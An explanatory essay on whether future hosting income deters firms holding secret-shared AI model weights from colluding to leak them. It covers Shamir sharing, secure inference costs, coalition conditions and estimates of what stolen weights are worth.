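# When repeated business keeps the hosts of secret-shared AI model weights honest

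## How weights are split among hosts, and the choice each host faces

An AI model's weights are the numbers, typically billions, that training adjusts until the model works well. To run the model, a computer turns the input into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer by layer, to produce an output. Anyone who has the weights and knows how the layers fit together can run the model. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, count the weights among the most valuable assets of a company that sells access to a model. The weights are also small enough to carry away. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights is a 140-gigabyte file, which fits on a USB stick.

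A developer can cut off a customer or change a password, but it can't take back leaked weights. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own machines without contacting the developer, and can make more copies. Nobody can verify that every copy has been deleted, so a leak is permanent, at least until newer models make the old weights worthless.

Developers often run their models on other firms' computers. In ordinary hosting, the weights sit unencrypted in memory, where the operator of the machines can read them (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). One remedy is to split the weights among several hosting firms, or hosts, so that no single host can read them. Hosts could still read the weights by cooperating, and the question is when the money they expect to earn by continuing to host would be enough to deter them.

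### Threshold secret sharing

Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, lets the owner of a secret number split it into n shares so that any t of them determine the number and any t − 1 reveal nothing about it. The number t is the threshold, and the scheme is called "t of n". If the owner instead cut the weights file into three pieces, one per host, each host could read a third of the weights.

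In a 2 of 3 scheme, the developer might split a weight whose value is 7. All arithmetic is modulo 11, so the numbers run from 0 to 10 and then wrap around to 0. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line f(x) = 7 + 3x, whose height at x = 0 is the secret. Host A receives the height at x = 1, which is 10. Host B receives the height at x = 2, which is 13, or 2 modulo 11. Host C receives the height at x = 3, which is 16, or 5 modulo 11.

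Two points determine a line, so A and B can recover the secret by pooling their shares. The line goes from 10 to 2 in one step, so its slope is −8, which is 3 modulo 11. One step back from A's point gives 10 − 3 = 7, the secret. Host A alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. The secret could be 7 with slope 3, 4 with slope 6, or 0 with slope 10. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and because the developer chose the slope at random, all eleven remain equally likely. A's share therefore holds no information about the secret, and a faster computer wouldn't help A find it.

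For a higher threshold t, the developer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree t − 1, which is a parabola when t = 3 (Halpern and Teague, 2004, *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*). The developer repeats this for every weight, using new random numbers each time and a modulus much larger than 11. Each share is as long as the number it hides, so each host stores a file at least as big as the model.

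### Running a model on shares

The hosts can compute with the shares without ever rebuilding the weights. Addition is the easy part, because each host can do it without sending anything to the others. Suppose a second secret is 2, and the developer shares it with slope 1, so that the hosts hold 3, 4 and 5. Each host adds its two shares, and the results are 2, 6 and 10 (modulo 11). These lie on the line 9 + 4x, so the hosts now hold shares of 9, the sum of the two secrets.

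Multiplication takes communication. Zhang, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *SecureRouter*, describe the standard method, which uses random numbers prepared in advance:

1. A dealer, who could be the developer, picks random numbers a and b, computes c = ab, and gives the hosts shares of all three.
2. To multiply two secrets x and y, the hosts compute shares of d = x − a and e = y − b, and reveal d and e to one another. Since a and b are random, d and e give away nothing about x and y.
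3. Each host computes its share of c + db + ea + de, which equals xy.

With x = 7, y = 2, a = 5 and b = 9, c is 45, or 1 modulo 11. The hosts reveal d = 2 and e = 4. The formula gives 1 + 18 + 20 + 8 = 47, which equals 3 modulo 11, as does 7 × 2 = 14. The dealer needs a new set of random numbers for each multiplication, because reusing a set would reveal the difference between two secrets.

Most of the computation in a language model is addition and multiplication. Other steps, such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions, require the hosts to exchange many rounds of messages. Zhang and colleagues report that these steps take more than 77% of the running time. At the end, each host sends its share of the output to the user, who combines the shares to get the answer.

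Researchers have built working prototypes. In one, described in *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026), several owners split their models into shares across a group of computing parties. The obstacle is speed. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that run models under cryptographic protection. The largest conventional model among them has 13 billion weights, a maximum that hasn't risen since 2024, while commercial models have passed a trillion. In published results for three-party secret sharing, the closest match to the arrangement in question, a model of 7 billion weights takes 164 seconds and requires 2.1 gigabytes of traffic per token (a word or part of a word). Das and colleagues project about 27 minutes per token at 70 billion weights and 2.6 hours at 405 billion.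 At 70 billion, a 600-token answer would take more than eleven days, whereas an ordinary GPU server needs tens of milliseconds per token.

The three-party figures also assume a fast local network. Rival hosting firms run separate data centres, and protocols with many rounds of messages slow down badly over long distances, so real hosts would probably run slower unless they put their machines side by side.

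Newer methods are faster but have drawbacks. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on a 64-token sequence in 10.6 seconds, using two servers with one GPU each. The run used up 160 gigabytes of key material, which a dealer has to prepare in advance for each run. The design also treats the weights as public by default and hides only the user's input. Hiding the weights as well would take more resources.

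Confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted while it works on them, is much closer to everyday use. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that it added roughly 9% to 30% to response times for two mid-sized models. But the developer has to trust the chip makers. Seo and colleagues also note that attackers can sometimes extract data from this hardware through side channels such as timing.

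Commercial clouds do not split frontier models among rival firms. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that customers can get its Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but each company offers the whole model rather than a share of it. The largest model that researchers have run from shares has 13 billion weights, so none of the three could be serving a frontier model that way. Keeping such hosts honest will therefore become a practical problem only if the overhead of running a model from shares falls by a factor of thousands.

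### The non-collusion assumption

Even if the cost falls, the mathematics protects the weights only while fewer than t hosts collude. Cryptographers usually just assume that the servers do not collude. *Silent Guardians* (2026) calls this assumption inherent to two-server protocols, because the two servers can rebuild the secret together but not alone.

Stronger protocols don't stop t hosts from pooling their shares to get the weights. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume hosts that follow the rules but try to learn what they can from the data they see. Only four also guard against hosts that break the rules, for instance by sending false messages. But t hosts that want the weights don't need to send false messages. They can keep serving users correctly while copying their shares onto one machine, and the developer sees nothing unusual in the service. Proofs of correct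 computation have the same gap, since they show that the answer is right but not who has read the weights.

A higher threshold t makes a leak harder to organise, but it also makes the service more fragile, because the hosts need t working shares to run the model. A 2 of 3 scheme keeps running if one host fails, while any single host can halt a 3 of 3 scheme. More hosts would ease this trade-off, and *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) reports tests with 11 to 63 parties. However many hosts there are, the developer is protected only if fewer than t of them are willing to leak. In a 2 of 3 scheme, two hosts can leak the weights together even if the third is honest.

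When cryptographers explain why hosts would be unwilling to combine their shares, the reason tends to be commercial. *MORSE* (2024) considers two servers from competing cloud providers. A provider that gives its share to its rival also provides evidence of a data breach, which the rival could use to sue it and win its customers. This deters collusion only if the rival would rather report the breach than profit from it. If the rebuilt weights are worth a great deal to both firms and each can incriminate the other, both may prefer to stay silent.

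Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, argue that a cloud provider follows the protocol because its business depends on customers' trust, which any detected tampering would destroy. They are right to look to future income, but they don't quantify the argument. Whether it holds depends on how much the future business is worth, how much the provider would gain by breaking the protocol, and how likely the customer is to find out.

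### The game

No published analysis appears to solve this exact problem, so the game below combines standard parts of repeated-game theory to put numbers on each host's choice. The dollar figures are illustrations, not estimates.

The players are the developer and the n hosts. Time runs in periods of one year, and each year goes as follows:

1. The developer pays every host with which it still does business. Each host earns its hosting margin π, which is what remains after its avoidable costs and after whatever the same capacity would have earned in its next-best use. In the running example π is $200 million a year.
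2. Each host either stays honest or joins a leak.
3. If at least t hosts join, they rebuild the weights and use, sell or publish them. This brings the group a one-time payoff G, of which one host's cut is g, here $1 billion. If fewer than t join, they get nothing.
4. The developer finds out whether anyone has traced a leak to a host. It never observes the hosts' choices directly. In the simplest version it traces every leak before the next year's payment.

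A host that joins a leak still collects that year's margin, so what it puts at risk begins with the following year.

The developer follows a trigger strategy. It keeps buying from a host until someone traces a leak to it, then ends all business with that host for good.

The hosts compare money now with money later using a discount factor δ, the value today of one dollar due next year. With δ = 0.9, next year's $200 million is worth $180 million today, and the following year's $200 million is worth $162 million. The factor accounts for the interest lost by waiting and the chance that the business ends first for some unrelated reason. For example, a 5% interest rate and a 5.5% yearly chance of such an ending give δ = 0.945 / 1.05 = 0.9.

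Predicting how the game will be played requires a definition of stable behaviour. One is the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that would not be carried out. Suppose the developer threatens to drop any host that leaks, but has nowhere else to buy capacity and would in fact keep buying. If the hosts believe the threat, none of them leaks, so the threat is never tested and the result is still a Nash equilibrium. A subgame-perfect equilibrium also requires that no player can gain by deviating at any point in the game, including points reached only after someone has deviated. The developer must then actually prefer to end the business once a host has leaked. It probably does if it expects a host that leaked one model to leak the next, and if other hosts charge about the same.

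Even this test is too lenient for secret-shared weights. When t is 2 or more, a lone host can't leak anything, so universal honesty passes at any margin, even zero. The danger is that t hosts leak together. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by treating each group that could leak as a single player, because its members can pay one another. The matching test for an individual host is whether it would complete the group if t − 1 others had already agreed to leak. It refuses if the future margins it would forfeit are worth at least its cut from the leak.

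Lin and colleagues study the published game most similar to the hosting game. A committee holds shares of a key that unlocks pending blockchain transactions, and a group that leaks the key pays a one-time penalty and leaves the committee. They prove that the penalty deters the group exactly when it is at least as large as the discounted value of all the transactions one leak unlocks. If a leaked key works forever and each round of transactions is worth v, the penalty must be at least v/(1 − δ), or ten times v when the discount factor δ is 0.9. The hosting game reverses the timing, since the gain arrives as a lump sum and the penalty is a stream of lost margins.

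As in their proof, any plan a host makes comes down to when, if ever, to leak, because a leak is irreversible and ends the relationship. This includes elaborate plans, such as behaving well for four years and leaking in the fifth. If π, g and δ never change, the host faces the same choice every year, so a leak that doesn't pay this year doesn't pay later either.

The game also treats each firm as one decision maker that cares only about money. In practice, a manager who expects to leave next year may value a ten-year contract very differently from the shareholders. An employee can steal a share without any decision by the firm, a government can demand one, and hackers can break into several hosts at once. Future hosting income gives a firm a reason to guard against such losses, but it does not deter the people who take the shares.

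## The basic condition for honest hosting

In the simplest version of the game, the developer traces every leak before the next year's payment, and its business with each host has no end date. A host collects this year's margin π whether or not it leaks, so it only has to compare its cut g with the value today of the margins from next year on. That value is the continuation value V:

V = δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1 − δ)

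(Multiplying the sum by δ removes its first term, so V − δV = δπ.) The host stays honest if V is at least as large as g:

δπ/(1 − δ) ≥ g, which is the same as δ ≥ g/(g + π)

In the running example, V is 0.9 × $200 million / 0.1, or $1.8 billion. The host's cut of a leak is $1 billion, so it stays honest with $0.8 billion to spare. It would stay honest at any discount factor of at least 1,000/1,200, or 0.833. With δ fixed at 0.9, its margin could fall to $111 million a year before leaking became more profitable than staying honest.

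| Discount factor δ | V as a multiple of the yearly margin | V with a margin of $200 million | Smallest margin that deters a $1 billion cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 4 | $0.8 billion | $250 million |
| 0.833 | 5 | $1.0 billion | $200 million |
| 0.90 | 9 | $1.8 billion | $111 million |
| 0.95 | 19 | $3.8 billion | $53 million |

V rises steeply as δ approaches 1. Raising δ from 0.90 to 0.95 more than doubles V, so a small error in estimating how much a host cares about the future can matter as much as a large error in estimating its margin.

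The $111 million is one year's interest on $1 billion at 11.1%, the yearly interest rate r that corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9. To keep a host honest, the developer has to pay it interest on the money it could have made by leaking.

This is the standard condition for a trigger strategy in repeated-game theory, and only its application to hosts is new. It is optimistic because a host risks less than V if it might escape detection or if its contract has a final year.

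### When hosts can pay one another

The condition for a single host takes its cut g as given. Hosts that plan a leak can bargain over the cuts, though, and one with a lot to lose will ask for more. Suppose t hosts could share a leak payoff of G. If G is larger than the sum of their continuation values, they can give each member its own V, divide what remains, and all come out ahead. If G is no larger than the sum, every possible split leaves at least one member with no more than its V, and that member has no reason to join. Honesty therefore requires, for every set of t hosts:

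sum of the members' continuation values ≥ G

Adding hosts to a group of t increases the future business the group has to lose. If the rebuilt weights are worth the same however many hosts take part, the larger group has nothing extra to gain, so the developer needs to check only groups of exactly t. Whether the weights are safe then depends on the t hosts with the least to lose, because their combined loss is the smallest.

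Lin and colleagues prove the general version for their committee of key holders, with one inequality for each group that can leak. *Elastic Restaking Networks* (2025) applies the same kind of test to blockchain networks whose validators put up deposits. Such a network is secure exactly when no coalition of validators has a profitable attack. Lin and colleagues also warn that when a larger group can earn more from a leak, the most dangerous group may not be the smallest. If all members face the same penalty, it is the group with the highest gain per member. For instance, a third host that brought customers for the stolen model might raise G by more than its own V.

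In one example of a 2 of 3 scheme, hosts A and B each have a continuation value of $1.8 billion, and host C has one of $0.3 billion. C's value could be this low because it earns only $33 million a year, or because it earns $200 million but has a discount factor of 0.6. A and B together have $3.6 billion to lose, but either of them together with C has only $2.1 billion to lose.

Fear of losing that business deters a leak worth $2.0 billion. A would want more than $1.8 billion for its share. That would leave less than $0.2 billion for C, which would be giving up $0.3 billion.

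A leak worth $2.5 billion is profitable for A and C. A can take $2.0 billion and C $0.5 billion, which leaves each $0.2 billion better off. A would refuse an equal split, because its $1.25 billion share is less than the $1.8 billion it would forfeit. A developer that tested each host against an equal split would wrongly conclude that C could not find a partner.

The three hosts have $3.9 billion at stake between them, which would be enough if the developer spread it evenly. The total needed is lowest, at nG/t, when every host has a continuation value of G/t, by the same reasoning as Lin and colleagues' result on the cheapest set of deposits. If G is $2.5 billion, each host in a 2 of 3 scheme needs $1.25 billion. At a discount factor of 0.9, that means a margin of $139 million a year per host, or $417 million in all. A 3 of 3 scheme needs only $278 million a year, and a 2 of 5 scheme needs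 $694 million. The developer has to pay each spare host enough to keep it honest, because it is another possible partner in a leak.

If A and B already earn their $1.8 billion, the cheapest fix is to pay C more. Raising C's margin from $33 million to $78 million a year brings its continuation value to $0.7 billion, which closes the gap for both pairs that include C. Spending the extra $44 million on A instead would leave B and C free to leak.

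Economists who study self-enforcing contracts add up the parties' stakes in a similar way. *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts* (MacLeod 2006) models a buyer who pays a promised bonus only if it is no larger than what the buyer expects to gain from future dealings with the seller. The seller honours a warranty on the same terms. Adding the two conditions gives a limit that depends only on the total gain from continuing. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) found that once this total is large enough, for any division of it there is a self-enforcing contract that supports that division. Payments between the parties to those contracts help them keep an honest bargain, but hosts can use such payments to make a dishonest one, because the host that loses least can compensate the one that loses most.

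Hosts may struggle to pay one another for a leak, because no court would enforce the agreement and a host that hands over its share first may never be paid. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019) describes a scheme meant to make such agreements fail. Each holder of a share leaves a deposit with an escrow service. Anyone who proves that holders have colluded collects a reward from the deposits, and all the other holders lose theirs. Each conspirator therefore does better by informing on the others, whatever the others do.

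Even so, Yakira and colleagues have to allow for side payments. A conspirator can make its promise of silence believable by locking up extra money that it forfeits if anyone informs, or its partner can offer it a bigger cut. The deposits have to be large enough to make both options too expensive. In their example of a lottery worth 1 million, 250 participants deposit 10,000 each, for a total of 2.5 times the value at stake. Two owners can collude profitably only if each controls at least 113 of the participants. An owner with fewer would gain more by informing, whereas a larger one would forfeit too many of its own deposits by doing so. Likewise, a developer gains little from splitting its weights between two hosts with the same parent company.

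The group condition is therefore a cautious test, since hosts that can't trust one another to pay may stay honest even when it fails. But it can also be too lenient, because it calculates a group's losses from leaking as if every other host stayed honest. If A expects B and C to leak next year, it may expect customers to get the model elsewhere. That makes A's future margins worth less and gives it more reason to leak now. Lin and colleagues leave open what happens when overlapping groups race to leak first.

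### Where the margin comes from

Everything so far depends on π, and a host isn't guaranteed a margin. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied the same problem in markets for ordinary goods, asking what stops a firm from selling shoddy products when buyers can't judge quality before they pay and no court will help them. In their model, when a firm cheats, every buyer hears about it and never buys from that firm again.

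The firm stays honest if its profit in a year of cheating is less than (1 + r)/r times its profit in an honest year. When r is 11.1%, the multiple is 10. The host in the running example would make $1.2 billion in the year of a leak, six times its usual $200 million, so it meets the condition. This is the same as the honesty condition for hosts if δ is written as 1/(1 + r), except in the borderline case.

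In their theory, the relevant quantity is the gap between the price and the firm's salvageable costs, meaning costs it could recover by using its resources elsewhere, so π is a margin rather than revenue. Suppose the developer pays a host $1 billion a year. If the host dropped the developer, it would save $300 million in power and staff, and it could rent the same GPUs to someone else for a net $500 million. It would therefore lose only $200 million a year. In a GPU shortage, another customer might pay as much as the developer does, in which case the host's continuation value would be zero even though its revenue was as high as ever.

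The main difficulty is that a price above cost attracts rivals. In a perfectly competitive market, they bid the price down until it just covers costs. An honest firm then has no profit to lose by cheating, and Klein and Leffler conclude that firms will always cheat. MacLeod derives the same result from a repeated game. If competition leaves no gain from trade, the threat to stop buying cannot make sellers maintain quality. So a developer that invites bids for its hosting every year and takes the lowest would save money but remove the hosts' reason to be honest.

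Klein and Leffler argue that buyers who understand the danger refuse to buy below the price that keeps sellers honest. Rivals can't win these buyers by undercutting that price, so they compete by spending money up front on assets that would be worthless if their customers left. In consumer markets, these might be an expensive sign or an advertising campaign. New firms keep entering until the up-front spending equals the value of the future margins.

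A host could spend $1.8 billion on secure rooms, dedicated network links and machines that suit only this developer. It would then earn $200 million a year, a return of 11.1%, which is the minimum it requires on its capital. The host makes no excess profit over the life of the deal, so rivals have no reason to compete for it. But once the host has spent the money, it would lose future margins worth $1.8 billion if the deal ended.

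The past spending explains how the margin can survive competition. It doesn't restrain the host by itself, since that money is gone whatever the host does next, and it matters only to the extent that the assets have no other use. If the host could resell them for $1 billion, it would lose $1.8 billion in income by leaking but recover $1 billion from the sale. The net loss of $0.8 billion is less than its cut from the leak, so it would leak. Standard GPUs have many possible buyers, so a building full of them gives a developer little protection.

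A developer could give a host more to lose, for example by owning the building where the host installs its equipment. Klein and Leffler describe franchise chains that own or lease the land under a franchisee's shop, so that a franchisee who loses the franchise also loses the fixtures it has paid for. But once the host has invested, the developer can demand a lower price, and the host will accept any price above its avoidable costs. The developer has some reason not to push the price too low, because in the running example below, a leak becomes worthwhile for the host if its margin falls below $111 million a year. However, the developer may not know what that threshold is.

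The host's other customers may matter more than any special building. Klein and Leffler point out that if buyers respond to cheating by avoiding everything a firm sells, the firm risks all of its business when it cheats on any one product. For a large cloud company, that could be many times the $200 million a year it earns from one developer. How much the company risks depends on whether its other customers would leave. Another AI developer with weights on the same company's machines probably would, while a retailer that rents storage might not care.

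The developer must also be willing to carry out its threat to leave. MacLeod notes that in many repeated games both sides would gain by forgiving a breach and starting again, and expecting this weakens the threat. One way to avoid the problem is to make the party that must leave indifferent between staying and leaving, as a developer is when other qualified hosts charge the same price. The developer therefore needs hosts that are easy to replace, but it must not use that bargaining power to push their margins down.

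Klein and Leffler call the extra payment "protection money", and buyers won't always find it worth paying. In their model, a higher price also makes cheating more profitable, because a cheating firm can sell more shoddy goods at that price. Hosts are easier to keep honest in this respect, because the price of hosting has no obvious effect on what stolen weights are worth. So in theory some margin is always high enough, but the developer may not be able to afford it. Klein and Leffler give money as an example of a good that private firms can't guarantee in this way, since it costs almost nothing to print and an issuer that cheats gains enormously. Copies of a model also cost almost nothing to make. If the necessary margins exceed what outside hosting is worth to the developer, the developer would do better to run the model on its own machines.

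### Paying for trust by the minute

*Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2025) shows how expensive it is to rely on people with no future income at stake to secure a system, as Bitcoin does. Bitcoin's record of transactions has no owner. Anonymous participants, called miners, run computers that compete to add the next block of transactions, about once every ten minutes, and the winner collects a reward. Anyone can join or leave. An attacker who has more computing power than all the honest miners combined can rewrite recent transactions and spend the same coins twice.

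Budish builds his argument from three relations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

1. Miners keep joining until they make no profit. If N units of computing power each cost c per block, and the reward is p per block, then Nc = p.
2. An attack must cost more than it brings in. If it takes as much computing as the honest miners do over a blocks, then aNc must be greater than the value of the attack.
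3. Putting p in place of Nc, the reward p must be greater than the value of the attack divided by a.

In his base case a is about 20, so each block's reward must be at least 5% of what an attacker could gain. A year has more than 52,000 blocks, so deterring a $1 billion attack costs about $2.6 trillion a year. That cost grows in proportion to the attacker's possible gain, and for a $40 billion attack it reaches the world's yearly output.

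Deterrence costs far less when the hosts are named and expect future business. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 2-of-3 scheme deters a leak worth $1 billion in total if the hosts' margins add up to $167 million a year. Bitcoin's figure is more than 15,000 times as large. The hosting figure assumes that the developer traces every leak, but the gap would still be wide even if many leaks went untraced.

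The gap arises because Budish compares a one-off gain with a flow of payments, whereas a host compares it with the present value of all its future margins. Bitcoin's protection at any moment is only as strong as the computing power that honest miners are paying for at that moment. Those miners make no profit, so they have no future profit to lose, and an anonymous attacker can come back under another name. A host has signed a contract in its own name, and the developer can refuse to deal with it again. An outsider also can't attack secret-shared weights just by renting more computers than the hosts have, because the attacker needs the hosts' shares.

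For two parties who deal with each other repeatedly, Budish gives the condition b − τ ≤ δτ/(1 − δ), where τ is what a party earns each period by cooperating and b is what it earns in the period when it cheats. For a host, τ is π and b is π + g, which gives the honesty condition again. The current payment drops out because the host collects it whether or not it cheats. An attacker on Bitcoin can likewise collect the block rewards during the attack, and Budish finds that under ideal conditions these rewards cover the attack's entire cost.

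Bitcoin would be much safer if attackers stood to lose the value of their equipment. Its miners use chips that do nothing else, and these would become worthless if an attack destroyed confidence in the currency. Budish estimates that counting this loss makes security about 2,500 times cheaper. But this protection relies on a collapse that would also ruin the honest miners, and someone who had bet against the currency might welcome one. A developer can target its punishment better, because dropping one host makes only that host's special equipment worthless.

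Repeated business does not protect a developer whose hosts resemble cryptocurrency miners. If the developer spread its shares across anonymous machines whose owners earned only enough to cover their costs and could rejoin under new names, those owners would have almost nothing to lose by leaking their shares, however much the developer paid them in total.

Budish finds that law, reputation and collateral are cheaper because their costs are largely fixed. A court that can punish theft deters many thefts without hearing most cases, and a firm's reputation protects all its sales. Collateral is cheap to hold because it keeps earning a market return, and Budish uses empirical estimates to put its extra cost at less than 1% of its value a year.

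A bond B that the host forfeits after a leak adds directly to what it has to lose, so the condition becomes V + B ≥ g. At Budish's rate, a $1 billion bond would cost under $10 million a year, whereas deterring the same $1 billion cut through the margin alone takes $111 million. The advantage of margins is that the developer can stop buying on a strong suspicion, whereas to collect the bond it probably has to prove to a court or an arbitrator that the host leaked. Klein and Leffler likewise expect explicit contracts where an outsider can cheaply check performance, and the threat of lost business where it can't.

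Budish doubts that repeated dealing is enough on its own when the stakes are high. In finance, a party that cheats can take the whole value of a transaction, while an honest party earns only a small gain from each one. Hosting has the same weakness if weights are worth far more than the fees for running them. A host whose share of the proceeds from stealing the weights equalled 50 years of hosting margins would need an annual discount factor of at least 0.98 to stay honest.

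## What a leak could pay a host

The running example puts a host's cut of a leak at $1 billion. A developer applying the honesty condition would have to estimate this figure, because there is no public market in frontier weights. One of the few published figures is Banerjee's guess, in the informal blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, that a state might pay $100 million or more. Banerjee also gives several reasons to doubt that the weights are worth much.

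The more a leak is worth, the more a developer has to spend to keep hosts honest. In a 2-of-3 scheme with equal cuts and a discount factor of 0.9, a host needs a margin of $5.6 million a year to turn down its half of a $100 million leak, and $1.1 billion a year if the leak is worth $20 billion.

### Own use, secret sale and publication

Hosts that have rebuilt the weights can run the model for themselves, sell it in secret or publish it.

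A host that runs its own copy of the model no longer has to pay the developer to use it. Suppose a host pays the developer $400 million a year for its staff to use the model, and could run a copy on its own machines for $150 million, including what those machines would have earned from other customers. It would save $250 million a year. If the model stays useful for two years, the savings are worth $475 million today. Each host can keep a full copy, so the hosts don't have to divide this gain, and the group's payoff G is the sum of what a copy is worth to each member.

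Selling access to outsiders would bring in more, but it is hard to do with stolen weights. Banerjee argues that a thief couldn't compete with the developer on price because it would lack the GPUs and economies of scale. The post's example is Russia, though, and a large cloud company is much better placed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100 GPUs were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used the equivalent of fewer than 4 million. The biggest hosts could therefore serve a stolen model cheaply.

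They couldn't do so openly, though. Banerjee points out that a developer can train its model to react to a secret passphrase, then type the passphrase into any service it suspects. A host that sold access under another name would give every customer, including the developer, evidence of a crime. A host is safest using the model only inside its own firm, but then the firm's needs limit the gain.

In a secret sale, the buyer pays the hosts and gets to use the model. There would probably be few buyers, because a buyer needs enough GPUs to run the model, a reason not to subscribe to it like everyone else, and a willingness to break the law. Neither side can go to court if the other cheats. The buyer will want to test the weights before paying, but once it has run them on its own machines, it has a copy.

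The hosts also can't prove that they won't sell the weights again. A company might pay $1 billion to be the only outside holder, but only $300 million if two of its rivals will have the model too. Buyers who expect further sales will offer the lower price. Selling three copies would then bring in $900 million, and more people would know about the leak. Each buyer could also resell its copy and undercut the hosts.

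The hosts could threaten to publish the weights, and the developer might pay more than anyone else to keep them private. But the hosts could keep a copy, so paying them would do little more than delay publication. The threat would also reveal the leak.

Publishing the weights helps everyone who has GPUs and would rather not pay the developer. It earns the hosts nothing directly, and it destroys the market for secret copies because buyers can get the weights for free. A host might rent out more GPUs to people who want to run the model, but it would compete for that business with every other cloud company.

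A host could also bet against the developer's stock before publishing the weights. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. A trader who sold $10 billion of borrowed shares would make $1 billion if the price fell by 10%. Brokers keep records of such trades, and a position that large, opened just before a leak, would attract investigators. For most hosting firms, publication probably pays the least of the three and is also the hardest to hide.

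### Why training cost is a poor measure

A buyer values stolen weights by what they add to its other options, not by what the developer spent to train them. Without them, the buyer could train a model itself, download open weights, which their developers have released for anyone to run, or use distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, collected through the public interface. The most it will pay for the stolen weights is their benefit to it, after serving costs and legal risk, minus the net benefit of the best of these alternatives.

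The table gives invented figures for one buyer, in billions of dollars over the model's useful life. The other routes bring smaller benefits because the resulting model is worse or arrives later.

| Route | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen weights | 3.0 | the price | 3.0 minus the price |
| Train its own model | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Distillation | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
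| Open weights | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

This buyer's best alternative is distillation, so it will pay at most $1.3 billion for the weights. If training cost $2 billion instead of $1 billion, the limit would still be $1.3 billion, because the buyer wasn't going to train a model anyway. If the developer blocked distillation, the limit would rise to $1.5 billion. If a better open model came out, with a benefit of $2.2 billion, the limit would fall to $0.8 billion.

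Training runs are also cheaper than many outsiders thought. Around December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If a rented GPU performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs roughly $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", according to a remark from Anthropic published by Willison (2025).

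The largest models may have cost more. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" allows exceptions. He considers a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Claude Fable 5, which would cost about $420 million at the same rates.

These sums cover only the computing for a successful run. A buyer that trained its own model would also have to pay for data, staff and failed experiments, and without the developer's methods it might need far more computing to get the same result. Anthropic guards those methods closely. When the nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration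 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Banerjee thinks stolen weights would reveal the model's architecture but little else about how to make one, so a thief would still have to work out how to build its successor.

Distillation is cheaper, and companies already use it on a large scale. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). The agencies conclude that this greatly shortened the companies' development times and cut their training costs. They also call DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained this way.

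The agencies advise developers to detect suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they receive, so that the copies turn out worse. This could create a problem for a developer with outside hosts, because a buyer will pay more for the weights when the model is harder to copy through its public interface.

Open weights limit the price in a similar way. Willison (2026) quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who found Claude Fable excellent but expensive. He found cheaper models, including the Chinese K3 and GLM, good enough for most of his team's code. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Moonshot AI trained K3 partly on data extracted from Claude Fable 5. A company that distils a model and then releases the result lowers what every other buyer would pay for the original.

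None of this limits the price of a model that the public can't use yet, because nobody outside the developer can query it and open models are further behind it. According to 凤凰网, the charts that Kaplan published show three such models, from August, September and November 2026, and the latest scores well above Anthropic's best released model. A developer can keep G down by giving outside hosts shares only of models it has already released.

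### Hosts that compete with the developer

Some hosts build their own AI models. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic tells investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Amazon sells its Nova models, and Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers.

Besides saving on subscriptions, a competitor can use the weights to improve its own model by distillation. The provider cannot limit its account or alter the answers, and the competitor can record the probability that the stolen model gave to each alternative for every word, which holds much more information than the answer alone. It can then sell the improved model as its own work. This avoids the main limit on own use, because the firm earns money from outside customers without offering them the stolen model.

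A rival could also use the stolen model for research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace, with AI as a plausible cause. A rival with the weights might not get the same boost. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, but in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) puts the share below half after counting the extra computing power that Anthropic gave its researchers.

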